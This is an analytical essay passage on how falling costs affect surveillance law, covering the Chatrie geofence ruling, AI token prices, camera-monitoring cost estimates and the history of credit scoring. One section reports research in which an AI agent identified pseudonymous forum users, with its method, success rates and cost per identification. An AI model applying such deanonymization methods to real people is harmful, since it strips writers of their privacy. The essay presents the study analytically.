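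The *Knotts* Court had refused to equate police efficiency with unconstitutionality, and Posner had made the same point. Bankston and Soltani reply that they welcome ordinary gains in efficiency and object only to radical increases in power that come without new legal limits. Their treatment of the beeper is consistent with this, since police could use one to cut their costs by more than half without a warrant. But their rule doesn't distinguish cheap methods that are alarming from those that are merely well designed. A device that found stolen cars for a hundredth of the old cost would also fail the test.

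Bankston and Soltani's rule is based on what surveillance costs, not how intrusive it is. Police sometimes use a Stingray, which imitates a phone mast to locate nearby phones. Because agents have to drive it around, it costs about $105 an hour, which is too expensive for the rule to require a warrant. Prices can also vary for reasons unrelated to privacy. T-Mobile charged 93 times as much as Sprint for a month of a customer's locations, though the data revealed much the same things. Bankston and Soltani answer that cost should supplement other tests, not replace them, and that the *Karo* ruling would still require a warrant if a Stingray located someone inside a home.

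The rule has one advantage over the older test, which is that lawyers can check the price of a surveillance method. Kerr had complained that hardly anyone knows how common particular kinds of surveillance are, which makes public expectations a poor guide for judges. The law professor Paul Ohm had proposed that solving a crime should take about as long today as it did in the past, but a judge would find that measure much harder to apply to a single device.

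### What the Supreme Court adopted

Kerr now considers his theory of equilibrium adjustment settled law. Stanford Law School's *A Path Forward for the Fourth Amendment* quotes him calling it the Court's "adopted methodology". He points to *Riley v. California* (2014), which required a warrant to search an arrested person's phone, and *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). The justices have also considered cost in their reasoning, but have not adopted a tenfold rule or any other multiple.

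In *Carpenter*, police investigating a string of robberies at Radio Shack stores ordered a phone company to hand over seven days of records showing which masts a suspect's phone had used. The Court held that this was a search. It repeated Alito's observation that long pursuits had been "difficult and costly and therefore rarely undertaken". It also stressed that phone companies keep such records on everyone and that police can use them to look into the past. Police couldn't do this before at any price, because officers can't go back and follow a person they didn't yet suspect. The Court was therefore responding partly to a new ability, which a ratio of old to new costs can't measure because the ability had no old cost.

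The next case began in May 2019, when a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000. Police had no suspect, so they got a geofence warrant, which orders a company to hand over data on all the phones inside a boundary at a certain time. Google's Location History service recorded a phone's position about every two minutes, to within about 20 metres. Google first gave police anonymous data on 19 people who had been within 150 metres of the credit union around the time of the robbery. It then gave them two hours of movements for nine of those people, and finally the names of three. One was Okello Chatrie, who was charged with the robbery.

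On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court held by six votes to three in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) that police carry out a search when they obtain Location History data, even if it covers only two hours. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for five justices, described *Carpenter* as a case about police who could "easily and cheaply" reconstruct anyone's movements. Location History, she wrote, let them do the same for any area with "no real effort", whether it was a crime scene, a protest march or a private home. She was equally concerned with scale, because officers in earlier times could not have watched unlimited numbers of people and places.

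The government argued that two hours was too short to matter. Kagan answered that two hours can show who attended a political rally or visited a clinic, and that the Fourth Amendment has never depended on how much police find. An officer who opens a front door a crack and sees only a rug has still searched the house. She also thought a time limit meant little when police could choose the two hours afterwards from a complete record. If police could get six hours of data without a warrant, she asked, could an officer request the morning's data and then, half an hour later, the afternoon's? These objections would apply equally to the 21-hour limit that the tenfold rule sets for GPS devices.

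Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result but not the reasoning. He asked why following Chatrie digitally for an hour or two should invade his privacy when an officer tailing him for the same time would not. One possible answer is that digital tracking costs less, but Gorsuch preferred to avoid the question. He treated the location record as Chatrie's own property, like a diary left in someone else's care, so it did not matter how little it cost police to read it.

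Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Sotomayor, would also have held that the later stages of the search were unconstitutional, because the warrant let officers choose whom to examine more closely. The officers first asked for further data and account details on all 19 people, and narrowed the list only because Google insisted. Google's refusal limited how many people they could examine, since asking for data on ten more would have cost the police almost nothing.

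Alito, whose concurrence in *Jones* had made the argument from cost influential, wrote the main dissent. The rough distinction he had drawn there in 2012 would have permitted collecting two hours of location data. He accused the majority of requiring a warrant whenever a new technology lets police get location information "easily". He argued that the Court had always weighed many qualities of a technology, and he listed "costliness" as one of nine. He also thought Chatrie had voluntarily given his data to Google. Justice Amy Coney Barrett agreed with him about that, but said she had no quarrel with *Carpenter*.

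Alito's charge is only partly fair. Kagan also relied on the precision of the data, on people's use of Location History as a personal journal, and on how little real choice they had about sharing it with Google. A cheap method without those features might not count as a search. But Alito is right that ease alone doesn't distinguish location data from bank records. Bank records can be just as revealing, and police may still obtain them without a warrant under a 1976 ruling. Seven of the nine justices signed opinions that treat cost as something the Court considers, but none suggested how large a fall in cost should count.

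The case also bears on Kerr's argument that the Supreme Court should usually wait until a technology and its uses have settled, because early rulings are likely to be mistaken. Seven years passed between the robbery and the decision, and by then Google had moved Location History onto users' own devices, so this kind of warrant no longer worked. Alito thought this a reason not to decide the case. Kerr's advice suits a technology that eventually stops changing, but if analysis keeps getting cheaper every year, a court could wait a long time while people go without the protection they used to have.

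The ruling may not help Chatrie himself, because courts usually let prosecutors use evidence that officers gathered in good faith under a warrant, even a defective one. But according to NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026), the decision will probably affect later investigations. Many other apps, such as the Starbucks app, still collect locations, and police who want those records will now normally need a warrant. It remains unclear whether anyone can draft a valid geofence warrant.

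### Whether analysis can be a search

The Supreme Court's 2026 decision in *Chatrie* concerns only the moment when police obtain data. AI models mainly change what happens afterwards, when an agency already holds the records, perhaps because it bought them or collected them for another purpose. The *Chatrie* majority did not say whether analysing data can be a search in its own right, and Bankston and Soltani left data mining for later work.

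The reasoning in the earlier cases gives some support for treating the analysis of data as a search. If people relied on the expense of surveillance to protect their privacy, it shouldn't matter whether the expense came from following a car or from making sense of a million journeys. The programme Posner imagined included both steps, since police would fit the trackers and then use software to find suspicious patterns. Gorsuch's definition of a search, looking over or through something in order to find something, offers another argument. He said that police searched Chatrie's data both when they made Google look through it and when they examined it themselves. But his argument depends on the data being Chatrie's property and on police having had no right to it in the first place. It is less clear that a tax office searches a taxpayer's property when it rereads a return that the taxpayer had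 to file.

The tenfold rule can give different answers for the same analysis, depending on whether the agency already holds the records. If it does, replacing the $200 analyst with a 50-cent model cuts its cost 400-fold, so the analysis would be a search. If it has to pay a phone company $30 for each record, its total cost falls only from $230 to $30.50, a factor of about 7.5, and the analysis would not be a search. The agency that already holds the most data would therefore face the stricter limit, which may be the right outcome but was hardly the rule's intended effect.

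Treating analysis as a search also raises a practical problem. Detectives have always reread old files, and a keyword search of a digital archive is far more than ten times cheaper than sending a clerk through paper. If judges required a warrant for every cheap analysis, police would need one to look up a licence plate. Posner's distinction between a suspect and the whole population avoids this problem. Officers could use a model on the file of someone they already suspected, but would need a judge's approval to run it on everyone's files to look for suspects.

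Courts are already considering requests of this kind. The law firm Paul, Weiss expects litigants to test *Chatrie* against "reverse" requests, in which police ask a company to find every user who fits a description. In 2023 Colorado's highest court required a warrant before Google could be made to identify people who had searched for particular words, but in 2025 Pennsylvania's highest court found that no warrant was necessary. Face recognition, which compares one photograph with a database of many, raises a similar question. In the Google cases, the company holds the records, so it can be served with a warrant and sometimes objects, as it did over the 19 phones. When an agency runs a model on its own files, it does not have to send a request to anyone outside the agency, and the people in the files may never learn of the search.

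## What it costs to have an AI model examine one person

The hypothetical benefits office paid 50 cents for a model to judge one claimant. In reality, the same job could cost anywhere from less than a cent to several hundred dollars, depending on the model and how long it works.

### Paying by the token

Companies that run language models for customers charge by the token, a piece of text that averages about three quarters of an English word. They quote prices per million tokens and charge more for the tokens a model writes than for those it reads. A model that examines a person usually reads a lot and writes a short verdict, so the reading price matters most.

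Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, collected the list prices of 318 models in March 2026. Reading a million tokens cost 1 cent with the cheapest and $150 with the most expensive. The table shows what it would cost to have each of three models examine a claimant's file of 50,000 words, or about 67,000 tokens, at prices that Du gives. The last column is for an agent, a model that works through a task in many steps and rereads material along the way. The consultancy Gartner (2026) estimates that agents use 5 to 30 times as many tokens per task as an ordinary chatbot.

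| Model | Price per million tokens read | Reading the file once | Agent working on the file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | $0.10 | Under 1 cent | 3 to 20 cents |
| Claude Opus | $15 | $1 | $5 to $30 |
| o1-pro | $150 | $10 | $50 to $300 |

A typical claimant in the office's largest group was worth $20 to it. If a model can judge the file in one reading, all three are worth using on that group. If the job needs an agent, the cheapest model is still worth using, Claude Opus may be, and o1-pro is not.

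### The price of a fixed ability

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, measured how fast prices have fallen by finding the cheapest model at each date that could match a given score on one of six standard tests. In March 2023, GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens, averaged over reading and writing. By December 2024, Phi 4, a much smaller model, beat GPT-4's score on a set of PhD-level science questions at 12 cents per million tokens. The price of matching that score fell about 40-fold a year. Across all tests and scores, prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold.

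Those rates are probably too high to project forward. Epoch AI's data end in February 2025, and prices fell fastest in the last year or so of that period. The data also leave out reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. Customers pay for that working, so a reasoning model can be cheap per token but expensive per answer.

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) calculated the cost of running each model on a test by multiplying its token prices by the number of tokens it used. With prices from April 2024 to late 2025, they found that the cost of reaching a given score on science and mathematics tests fell 5-fold to 10-fold a year. That rate applies to the models that offered the best value at each date. For all models together, the fall was smaller by almost a factor of two. They had too little data on software engineering to rule out the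 possibility of no progress at all.

A later comparison by Epoch AI fits the same range. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, but the total cost still fell about threefold in eight months, or roughly fivefold a year.

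*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls about sixfold a year, with a range from no improvement to 50-fold. It does not estimate the price of using a model. In the formula F + n × c, training is part of the fixed cost F, which an AI company usually pays. Cheaper training lets more organisations build their own models, but it doesn't directly lower the cost of reading one more file.

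How fast the price falls also depends on how hard the work is. Gundlach and colleagues sorted models by their science scores and found that the price of reaching the highest scores fell about 31-fold a year, while the price of reaching the lowest fell only 1.7-fold. So an examination that only the best models can do now may become cheap within a year or two. Simple reading is getting cheaper slowly, but it already costs so little that this hardly matters. A tenfold cut in the price of the cheapest reading of the claimant's file would save the office about half a cent, while half an hour of a caseworker's time to check the result costs $25.

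### Why bills rise while prices fall

People who pay for the newest models may not have seen their costs fall. Gundlach and colleagues found that the total cost of running their benchmarks stayed flat or rose, because people kept testing larger models that wrote longer chains of reasoning. Du found no clear downward trend in the list prices of flagship models, while prices in the cheapest class halved about every 1.1 years. Du sorted models into classes partly by price, so a model that became cheap enough dropped out of the expensive class, which could make prices appear to fall more slowly than they did.

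Du also found that reasoning models cost on average 31.5 times as much per token as other models, though the gap was far from steady. OpenAI charged $15 per million tokens read for its reasoning model o1, and then the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival at 55 cents. Du concludes that the premium came from OpenAI's market power, since DeepSeek could hardly have charged so little if reasoning were inherently expensive to provide. Du seems right about the price per token, but long reasoning still uses more tokens.

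Chip costs could also slow the fall in inference costs. In October 2026, Phillips reported in *The AI boom has a new complication* (2026) that several public indexes of token prices had fallen sharply. The next month, Phillips reported in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (2026) that rents for GPUs, the chips that run most AI models, had risen over the year. Memory, which is scarce, made up 63% of the component cost of AI chips by May 2026, up from 52% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

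Companies can offset some of this by getting more work out of each chip. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of computing supported about 1.8 times as much agent work. Gartner forecasts that by 2030 providers will pay over 90% less than in 2025 to run a model with a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it). That is a fall of only about 1.6-fold a year, but the cost of the same work could fall faster, because a smaller model may be able to do it by then, as Phi 4 did the work of GPT-4.

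An agency that sends its files to a commercial provider pays the token price, which has been falling. An intelligence agency that won't let its files leave the building has to buy or rent chips, and GPU prices have been rising. *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) cites data from Ramp, which handles corporate spending, that put the effective price firms paid per token 41% lower in September 2026 than in March. At that rate the price would fall almost threefold in a year, though part of the drop may come from firms switching to weaker models.

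For examining people, the price of a fixed level of ability matters more than the price of the best model. A benefits file is no harder to read this year than last year, so once a model can read it well enough, the office can keep the same standard and pay less each year. An AI company that wants to top the benchmarks has to pay for the newest and largest model every time. The office might also pay more for a better model if the added accuracy were worth it, but it wouldn't have to. The price of the best model matters mainly for work that has only just become possible, as identifying the person behind an anonymous account was until 2026.

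### Finding the person behind a pseudonym

Practical obscurity protects most people who write online under a pseudonym, because few investigators would spend hours on a stranger's forum posts. Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI agent could do the investigating instead in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*.

Researchers tested an AI agent on 338 users of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, whose real identities they knew because the users had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. They removed names, links and other direct identifiers, gave the agent a description based on what each user had written, and let it search the web. The agent correctly named 226 people (67%), named the wrong person 25 times, and declined to guess in nearly all the other cases. Its precision, the share of the names it gave that were right, was 90%.

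Each attempt cost $1 to $4, so trying all 338 profiles would cost $338 to $1,352, or about $1.50 to $6 for each of the 226 correct identifications. Lermen and colleagues say the same work could take a human investigator hours. Four hours at the caseworker's $50 an hour would cost $200 per attempt, 50 to 200 times as much.

Users of the results don't know which 25 of the 251 names are wrong. If an employee spent half an hour confirming each name, the checks would cost $6,275 and raise the price to between $29 and $34 per correct identification. A company that wanted to target advertisements might skip the checks. A government should confirm the names before arresting the writers, although it could save money by not doing so.

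Most people would be much harder to identify than these 338, as Lermen and colleagues acknowledge. They chose not to unmask real pseudonymous users of Hacker News or Reddit, so they tested people who had published their own identities and may never have cared much about anonymity. They argue that this inflates the share of people the agent finds, but not its rate of wrong guesses, because a careful attacker can decline to guess when the evidence is weak. Their smaller tests leave some doubt about that. On two groups of Reddit users, the agent found 25% to 52% of people, and only 72% to 90% of the names it gave were right.

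The test nearest to a real case used interviews Anthropic had published, in which 125 scientists described how they use AI, with some identifying details removed. Lermen and colleagues ran the agent on the 33 who had talked about their past research. It named 11, and the researchers judged nine of those correct. They had no answer key, so they compared each transcript with the scientist's public record by hand, and they warn that they can't be sure of the true rate. At the same $1 to $4 per attempt, each correct identification would have cost about $4 to $15, counting the failed attempts.

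The price also depends on how many people could be the writer. In a separate test, Lermen and colleagues tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to Hacker News accounts while keeping 90% of the matches correct. They found 68% of the right accounts among 1,000 candidates and 55% among 89,000. Their estimate of about 27% for 100 million candidates is a long extrapolation. An older method that relied on lists of attributes, such as employers and cities, found almost none of the right accounts.

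People who write more are cheaper to identify. When Lermen and colleagues tried to link film fans' posts across Reddit forums, again with 90% precision, they succeeded for 3% of the people who had mentioned only one film in both places and 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more. At the same cost per attempt, each successful identification would be about 15 times cheaper in the second group. This is a large part of why no single per-person cost will fit everyone.

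In 2023 *Beyond Memorization*, by Robin Staab and colleagues, showed that language models could infer a writer's location, occupation and income from ordinary posts. Knowing that a writer is a nurse in Melbourne narrows the search, but someone still has to work out which nurse. Lermen and colleagues built on this work, and their 2026 agent also identified the writer.

Both teams describe the change as a fall in cost. Lermen and colleagues write that models threaten pseudonymity not necessarily "by exceeding human capability" but "by reducing cost", because they rely on "the same signals that a skilled investigator would recognize". They also say that some of their attacks were impossible before, because older programs needed data in tables and could not work from ordinary prose. Both statements can be true because computers gained an ability that a person with enough time already had. For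 an agency that could already pay for that person's time, the change is mostly a lower cost.

The discount has probably grown since the paper appeared in February 2026. If the price of a given level of AI ability kept falling by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, an attempt that cost $1 to $4 in February would cost about 15 cents to $1 in December.

### Watching every camera in America

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts the Dwarkesh Podcast, made the best-known estimate of what mass surveillance would cost with current models. Patel's March 2026 essay starts from 100 million security cameras in the United States. A model looks at one image from each camera every ten seconds, each image takes up 1,000 tokens, and an openly available model reads a million tokens for 10 cents. The annual cost is

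cameras × images per year × tokens per image × price per token.

A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so each camera produces 3.15 million images, or 3.15 billion tokens. At 10 cents per million tokens, that costs $315 per camera, or $31.5 billion for all of them. Patel rounds this to $30 billion.

Every input is a guess, and the total changes in proportion to each. In a court brief supporting Anthropic, employees of OpenAI and Google estimated that there were about 70 million cameras in 2018. The table shows how the total changes when one assumption changes at a time.

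| Assumption | Per camera per year | All cameras per year |
|---|---|---|
| Patel's figures | $315 | $31.5 billion |
| 70 million cameras | $315 | $22.1 billion |
| One image a minute | $53 | $5.3 billion |
| One image a second | $3,154 | $315 billion |
| 250 tokens per image | $79 | $7.9 billion |
| A model that costs $1 per million tokens | $3,154 | $315 billion |
| A 50-token note on each image, at four times the reading price | $378 | $37.8 billion |

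What the system can see depends most on the interval between images. Someone walking at a normal pace covers about 14 metres in ten seconds and could cross a camera's whole view between two images. But many cameras point at empty corridors and car parks, and simple software can detect that nothing has moved. If that let the model skip nine images in ten, Patel's total would fall to about $3 billion.

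These prices are per camera, not per person. Spread over some 340 million Americans, $31.5 billion is about $93 each, but that pays for notes such as "man in a red jacket enters a pharmacy". Patel's estimate doesn't include recognising the man or connecting this sighting to others, both of which are needed to reach a conclusion about an identifiable person.

Patel also leaves out the costs of access, bandwidth, storage and checking. Rough assumptions give an idea of how large the first three could be. Shops, landlords and households own many of the cameras, and paying them $5 a month for access to each one would cost $60 a year per camera. If each image takes up 100 kilobytes, a camera produces 315 gigabytes a year. Sending those images would cost about $3 at 1 cent per gigabyte, and storing them for a year would cost about $76 at 2 cents per gigabyte per month. The agency could avoid most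 of the storage bill by keeping only the model's notes, which would fill less than a gigabyte.

Having employees check the images the model flags would probably cost the most. If the model flagged one image in 10,000 and an employee spent a minute on each at $50 an hour, the checks would cost $263 per camera. Nationally, they would require about 260,000 full-time employees. An agency could flag fewer images, or it could skip the checks and risk acting on false alarms across a whole population.

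On these assumptions, each camera costs $717 a year, and the model accounts for less than half of that. A tenfold fall in token prices would cut the total to $433, and another tenfold fall would cut it only to $405. If the agency neither checked the results nor stored the images, costs other than the model would fall to $63, and token prices would matter much more.

Patel expects that price to fall tenfold every year. The national bill would then drop to $3 billion, then $300 million, and by 2030 perhaps to less than the cost of remodelling the White House. The table applies other measured or forecast rates of decline to the original $31.5 billion over four years.

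| Yearly fall in price | Where the rate comes from | Model cost in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 50-fold | Epoch AI's median, to early 2025 | $5,000 |
| 10-fold | Patel; top of the main range in Gundlach and colleagues | $3.2 million |
| 5-fold | Bottom of that range | $50 million |
| 1.9-fold | Du's cheapest class of models | $2.5 billion |
| 1.7-fold | Weakest models in Gundlach and colleagues | $3.8 billion |
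| 1.6-fold | Gartner's forecast for a model of fixed size | $5 billion |

The first row isn't credible, because it implies that the government could watch the whole country for the price of a used car. The tenfold row is also doubtful, though less so. It would require a model that reads a billion tokens for a cent, a thousandth of the price of the cheapest model in Du's survey. Describing a camera image is also a fairly easy task, and Gundlach and colleagues found that prices fell most slowly for easy tasks. Small models cost around 10 cents per million tokens in 2024, according to Epoch AI's data, and Patel used the same price in 2026. The models available at that price improved over those two years, but the price did not fall much.

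The slower rates therefore seem more likely for this job, unless someone builds a small specialised program that can describe images without a general language model. For harder work, such as connecting a month of sightings into an account of someone's life, a tenfold fall in cost each year is a reasonable guess, at least in the first years after a model can do it.

At Patel's current price, an agency could already use a model to watch 10,000 cameras in one city for about $3.2 million a year. Having guards watch the same cameras around the clock, with 20 screens each, would cost $219 million a year at $50 an hour.

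## Credit scoring and individual prices

Lenders have been able to judge people cheaply for longer than any other business. Early in the twentieth century, a lender had to send somebody to ask whether a stranger was likely to repay. By the 1990s, a computer could calculate a score from the stranger's records in seconds. If the argument about falling costs is right, lenders should have judged many more people once judging became cheap. They did, but much later than the fall in the cost of analysis alone would suggest.

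### From the ledger to the scorecard

Nineteenth-century shopkeepers who sold on credit knew most of the customers in their ledgers. This knowledge was local, so in 1841 the New York merchant Lewis Tappan founded an agency whose correspondents reported on the honesty and habits of distant traders. Later in the century, credit bureaus began to pool retailers' records of ordinary customers. But even the largest bureaus of the 1960s covered only a few cities, according to the Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring and Its Effects* (2007).

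Banks that made personal loans asked each applicant about their age, sex and marital status, among other things (Chapman, 1940, *Factors Affecting Credit Risk in Personal Lending*). Durand (1941), in *Risk Elements in Consumer Instalment Financing*, noted that because the loans were small, the investigation was usually simple and cheap. Lenders turned few people away and charged everyone enough to cover the losses. They were following the same rule as the invented benefits office, which did not spend $200 examining someone worth $20 to it.

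The economist David Durand collected samples of loans that had gone well or badly and compared the borrowers. People who had held a job for a long time were more common among the good loans, as were people with bank accounts. Women were considerably better risks than men, which surprised several credit executives. A borrower's income was unrelated to repayment in most of the cash-loan samples.

Durand combined these factors into formulas that predicted repayment better than any single factor could, but doubted that lenders would get much use from them. The formulas left out the applicant's character and past payments, for which Durand had no data. They were based on samples of people whom lenders had already approved, so lenders could learn little from them about the people they had refused. Also, only trained mathematicians could follow the formulas.

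In 1958 Bill Fair and Earl Isaac built the first commercial scorecard systems for a finance company in St Louis. It took until the end of the 1970s for most of the largest banks, finance companies and card issuers to adopt the method, and even then they mainly scored people who had applied to them. Credit histories were patchy and expensive, so lenders had no practical way to look up people who weren't already customers. In the 1980s three national bureaus emerged and began to sell scores on almost anyone with a credit record. Lenders had been able to calculate scores cheaply for about 30 years by then, but they couldn't score strangers until the data also became cheap.

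### How a scorecard works

To build a scorecard, a statistician takes a sample of past loans, including what the lender knew at the start of each loan and whether the borrower repaid. By a traditional rule of thumb, the sample needs at least 1,500 loans that went bad. The statistician then uses logistic regression to estimate how much each fact about the borrower raised or lowered the odds of repayment, and turns those effects into points. According to the Federal Reserve, a typical model uses 8 to 15 facts. The invented example here uses four.

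| Fact about the applicant | Points |
|---|---|
| Share of credit limit in use | Over 90%: 10. From 50% to 90%: 25. Under 50%: 45 |
| Late payments in the last two years | Two or more: 5. One: 25. None: 50 |
| Age of oldest account | Under 2 years: 10. From 2 to 10 years: 25. Over 10 years: 40 |
| Applications for credit in the last year | Four or more: 5. One to three: 20. None: 25 |

Suppose that 100 points means ten people repay for every one who doesn't, and that each extra 20 points doubles those odds. The odds of repayment are then

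10 × 2^((score − 100) / 20).

Ana uses 60% of her credit limit, has never paid late, opened her first account five years ago and applied for credit twice last year. She scores 25 + 50 + 25 + 20 = 120 points. Ben is close to his limit and has paid late once, but he has had an account for 12 years and applied for nothing last year, so he scores 100. Carla is the same as Ana except that she has three late payments and four recent applications, and she scores 60.

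The last column shows how much the lender must earn on each repaid loan to break even if it loses $1,000 on each default.

| Applicant | Score | Odds of repayment | Chance of default | Break-even charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 120 | 20 to 1 | 4.8% | $50 |
| Ben | 100 | 10 to 1 | 9.1% | $100 |
| Carla | 60 | 2.5 to 1 | 28.6% | $400 |

A lender that charges everyone $100 will accept Ana and Ben and refuse Carla. Durand thought the real task of credit analysis was to find which poor risks were unprofitable "at the prevailing rates". A lender with scores can instead vary the rate by borrower, offering Ana a loan for $60 and Carla one for $450, though the higher charge may itself make Carla more likely to default.

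A loan officer who refused anyone with a late payment would have turned Ben away without considering his 12-year record. A scorecard lets strength in one area make up for weakness in another, and it treats applicants with the same facts alike. But an officer who read Ben's file might have noticed that the late payment was the bank's mistake, which a scorecard can't detect.

Real credit scores distinguish well between risky and safe borrowers. The FICO score, the best-known product of Fair and Isaac's company, runs from 300 to 850. By the company's figures, about 40% of new accounts opened by people with scores below 520 went bad, compared with less than 1% for people with scores of 760 or above.

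### How much cheaper a decision became

Consumer lenders already used credit scoring widely, and mortgage and small-business lenders were adopting it, when Federal Reserve economist Loretta Mester explained the method in *What's the point of credit scoring?* (1997). American Banker's *Would Credit Scoring Backfire in a Recession?* reported that scoring had cut review times for small-business loan applications from an average of 12 hours to as little as 25 minutes. In American Banker's *Credit Scoring by Big Banks Is Forcing Smaller Ones To Cut Loan*, a bank executive said that technology could lower the cost of making a loan from about $1,000 to $75.

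Those are best cases, because they assume that nobody rereads the file. Chase Manhattan automatically approved the top 10% of applications and rejected the bottom 10%, but its lenders still reviewed the 80% in between. If each review took 12 hours and each of the other applications took 25 minutes, the average was 9.7 hours, a saving of less than a fifth. Fair, Isaac recommended that banks review no more than 20% by hand. At 20%, the average would fall to 2.7 hours on the same assumptions. As with the benefits office, the time saved depended mostly on how many results a person had to check.

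The largest claims came from mortgage lending. In the mid-1990s Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two companies that buy most American mortgages from lenders, released software to judge applications. In 1998 the federal housing department, HUD, said that Freddie Mac's system, Loan Prospector, cut an evaluation from about four weeks to two minutes. HUD's secretary, Andrew Cuomo, called this more than 20,000 times faster, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FHA to Use Computerized Loan System*. The arithmetic is right, but it compares two minutes of computing with four calendar weeks, most of which the file presumably spent waiting. Final approval still took a week or two because lenders needed an appraisal, title records and a survey of the property.

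Freddie Mac's own estimate of the savings was much lower, at $300 to $650 in closing costs per loan, according to American Banker's *Underwriting Software Turning Small Lenders Into Bigger Competitors*. Freddie Mac (2025) announced that further automation could save lenders up to $1,500 a loan. If so, considerable expense remained after three decades in which the underwriting decision itself took minutes.

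Freddie Mac's Loan Prospector reviewed 38,248 loans in 1995 and 9.5 million in 2003, according to ALTA's *Freddie Mac's Loan Prospector Service Reviews 9.5 Million Mortgage Loans In 2003* (2004). Lenders would have judged most of these borrowers by hand if the software hadn't existed, and falling interest rates had also set off a boom in refinancing. The 250-fold increase therefore shows how quickly lenders switched methods, but it is weak evidence of how many more people they judged because of a lower price.

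### What lenders did next

The clearest rise in coverage came when lenders began judging people who had not asked for a loan. A lender could buy scores on strangers and mail an offer to everyone above a certain score. Feldman (1997), in *Credit scoring and small business loans*, argues that scoring made preapproved credit card offers possible. Wells Fargo used the same approach to issue $1.4 billion in preapproved credit to small businesses in 1995. By 2007 the three national bureaus held records on about 225 million people and produced more than a billion reports a year. Fair Isaac estimated that its scores were used in over 10 billion credit decisions annually.

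Scoring also let lenders charge riskier borrowers more. Feldman reports that Wells Fargo was charging its higher-risk small businesses about 17%, which was 8.75 percentage points above the prime rate, the benchmark that banks charge their best customers. Feldman expected low-risk borrowers to pay less, partly because they would no longer share the cost of having loan officers review every applicant. Borrowers who still needed a full review would have to cover the cost of those reviews, so a business with unusual circumstances could pay more even if it was no riskier than before.

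The new software changed the rules of lending as well as its speed. Early versions of Fannie Mae's system mainly automated the company's existing manual guidelines, while Freddie Mac's system, Loan Prospector, used new rules based on statistics. *Financial Technology and the 1990s Housing Boom* (Johnson and Tzur-Ilan, 2024) used this difference to separate the effect of the new rules from the effect of automation. It found that adopting Loan Prospector raised lending to people borrowing a lot relative to their income by around 18%, and that places served by its early adopters had an early housing boom. The boom raised prices for everyone who bought a house there.

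By 2007, insurers and companies that screened job applicants and tenants also used credit scores heavily, according to the Daily Herald. *FTC Releases Report on Effects of Credit-Based Insurance Scores*, on the legal-news site beSpacific, summarises what the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, found about car insurance. Black and Hispanic drivers had lower scores on average, so the use of scores probably made them pay relatively more.

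A score may suit a decision less well the further that decision is from lending. Mary Louis, a tenant in Massachusetts with a housing voucher and a long record of paying rent, was refused a flat because a screening company, SafeRent, gave her a low score. Her lawyers argued that the score relied on her credit history and ignored the voucher, which guaranteed most of the rent. In 2024 SafeRent settled a class action for more than $2 million without admitting wrongdoing, and agreed to stop scoring applicants with vouchers in that way.

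### Who gained and who lost

In 2003 Congress ordered a study of credit scoring that remains the broadest evidence on how scores affect different groups. Federal Reserve economists took the credit records of 301,536 anonymous people as of June 2003 and checked 18 months later who had fallen seriously behind on a debt. Credit records don't contain race, so the economists obtained it from the Social Security Administration. They built their own scoring model, which used 19 facts chosen from 312.

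The scores predicted repayment within every group. When the economists ranked people from 1 to 100, Black people averaged 25.6, Hispanic people 38.2, white people 54.0 and Asian people 54.8. People under 30 averaged 34.3, and those aged 62 or over averaged 68.1. Differences in age, sex, marital status, neighbourhood and estimated income accounted for more than half of the gap between Black and white people, and about three-quarters of the gap between Hispanic and white people.

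The economists then rebuilt the model with people of a single race to test whether it was using credit facts as a stand-in for race. The scores hardly changed, so it wasn't. The length of a person's credit history did partly stand in for age. Recent immigrants, who look like young people on paper because their American records are short, repaid better than their scores predicted. Black borrowers repaid somewhat worse than others with the same scores, and they paid somewhat higher interest on car and instalment loans. Differences in wealth or employment might explain some of this, but the Federal Reserve had no data on either.

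So the gaps came more from unequal financial circumstances than from a flaw in how the scores were calculated. They can still do harm, because a scorecard raises the price of the next loan for people who have had money trouble, which makes further trouble more likely.

The Federal Reserve concluded that credit had become more available over the 25 years before its study and that scoring had probably helped, but it found no compelling evidence that any one group had gained markedly more than the others. It could say little about the size of the effect because scoring had become standard decades before anyone studied it. Some people gained nothing from scoring because they had little or no credit history. In the Minneapolis Fed's *Credit scoring and the credit-underserved population*, Fair Isaac estimates that 54 million American adults had no usable score for this reason. Lenders left these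 people out for lack of data, not because a score cost too much.

*The Impact of Information Technology on Consumer Lending* (Einav, Jenkins and Levin, 2009) studies one lender before and after it adopted credit scoring. The company sold used cars on credit to people with low incomes and poor credit records, at interest rates close to 30%. Until June 2001, its dealers did not look at credit histories and asked every buyer for at least $600 up front. Headquarters then began to score each applicant and set the minimum down payment by score, up to $1,500 for the riskiest. The paper compares 2000 with the year starting in July 2001.

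After the company adopted credit scoring, its profit rose by roughly $1,000 per loan, on loans averaging about $9,000. Almost one in four of the riskiest applicants had bought a car before scoring, and fewer than half as many did afterwards. The default rate among these buyers fell from 70% to 62%. The safest applicants kept buying at the same rate, but the company let them borrow more for better cars. Those cars cost the company $431 more and sold for $1,125 more, so most of the price increase was extra markup. Interest rates stayed at or near the legal maximum for everyone.

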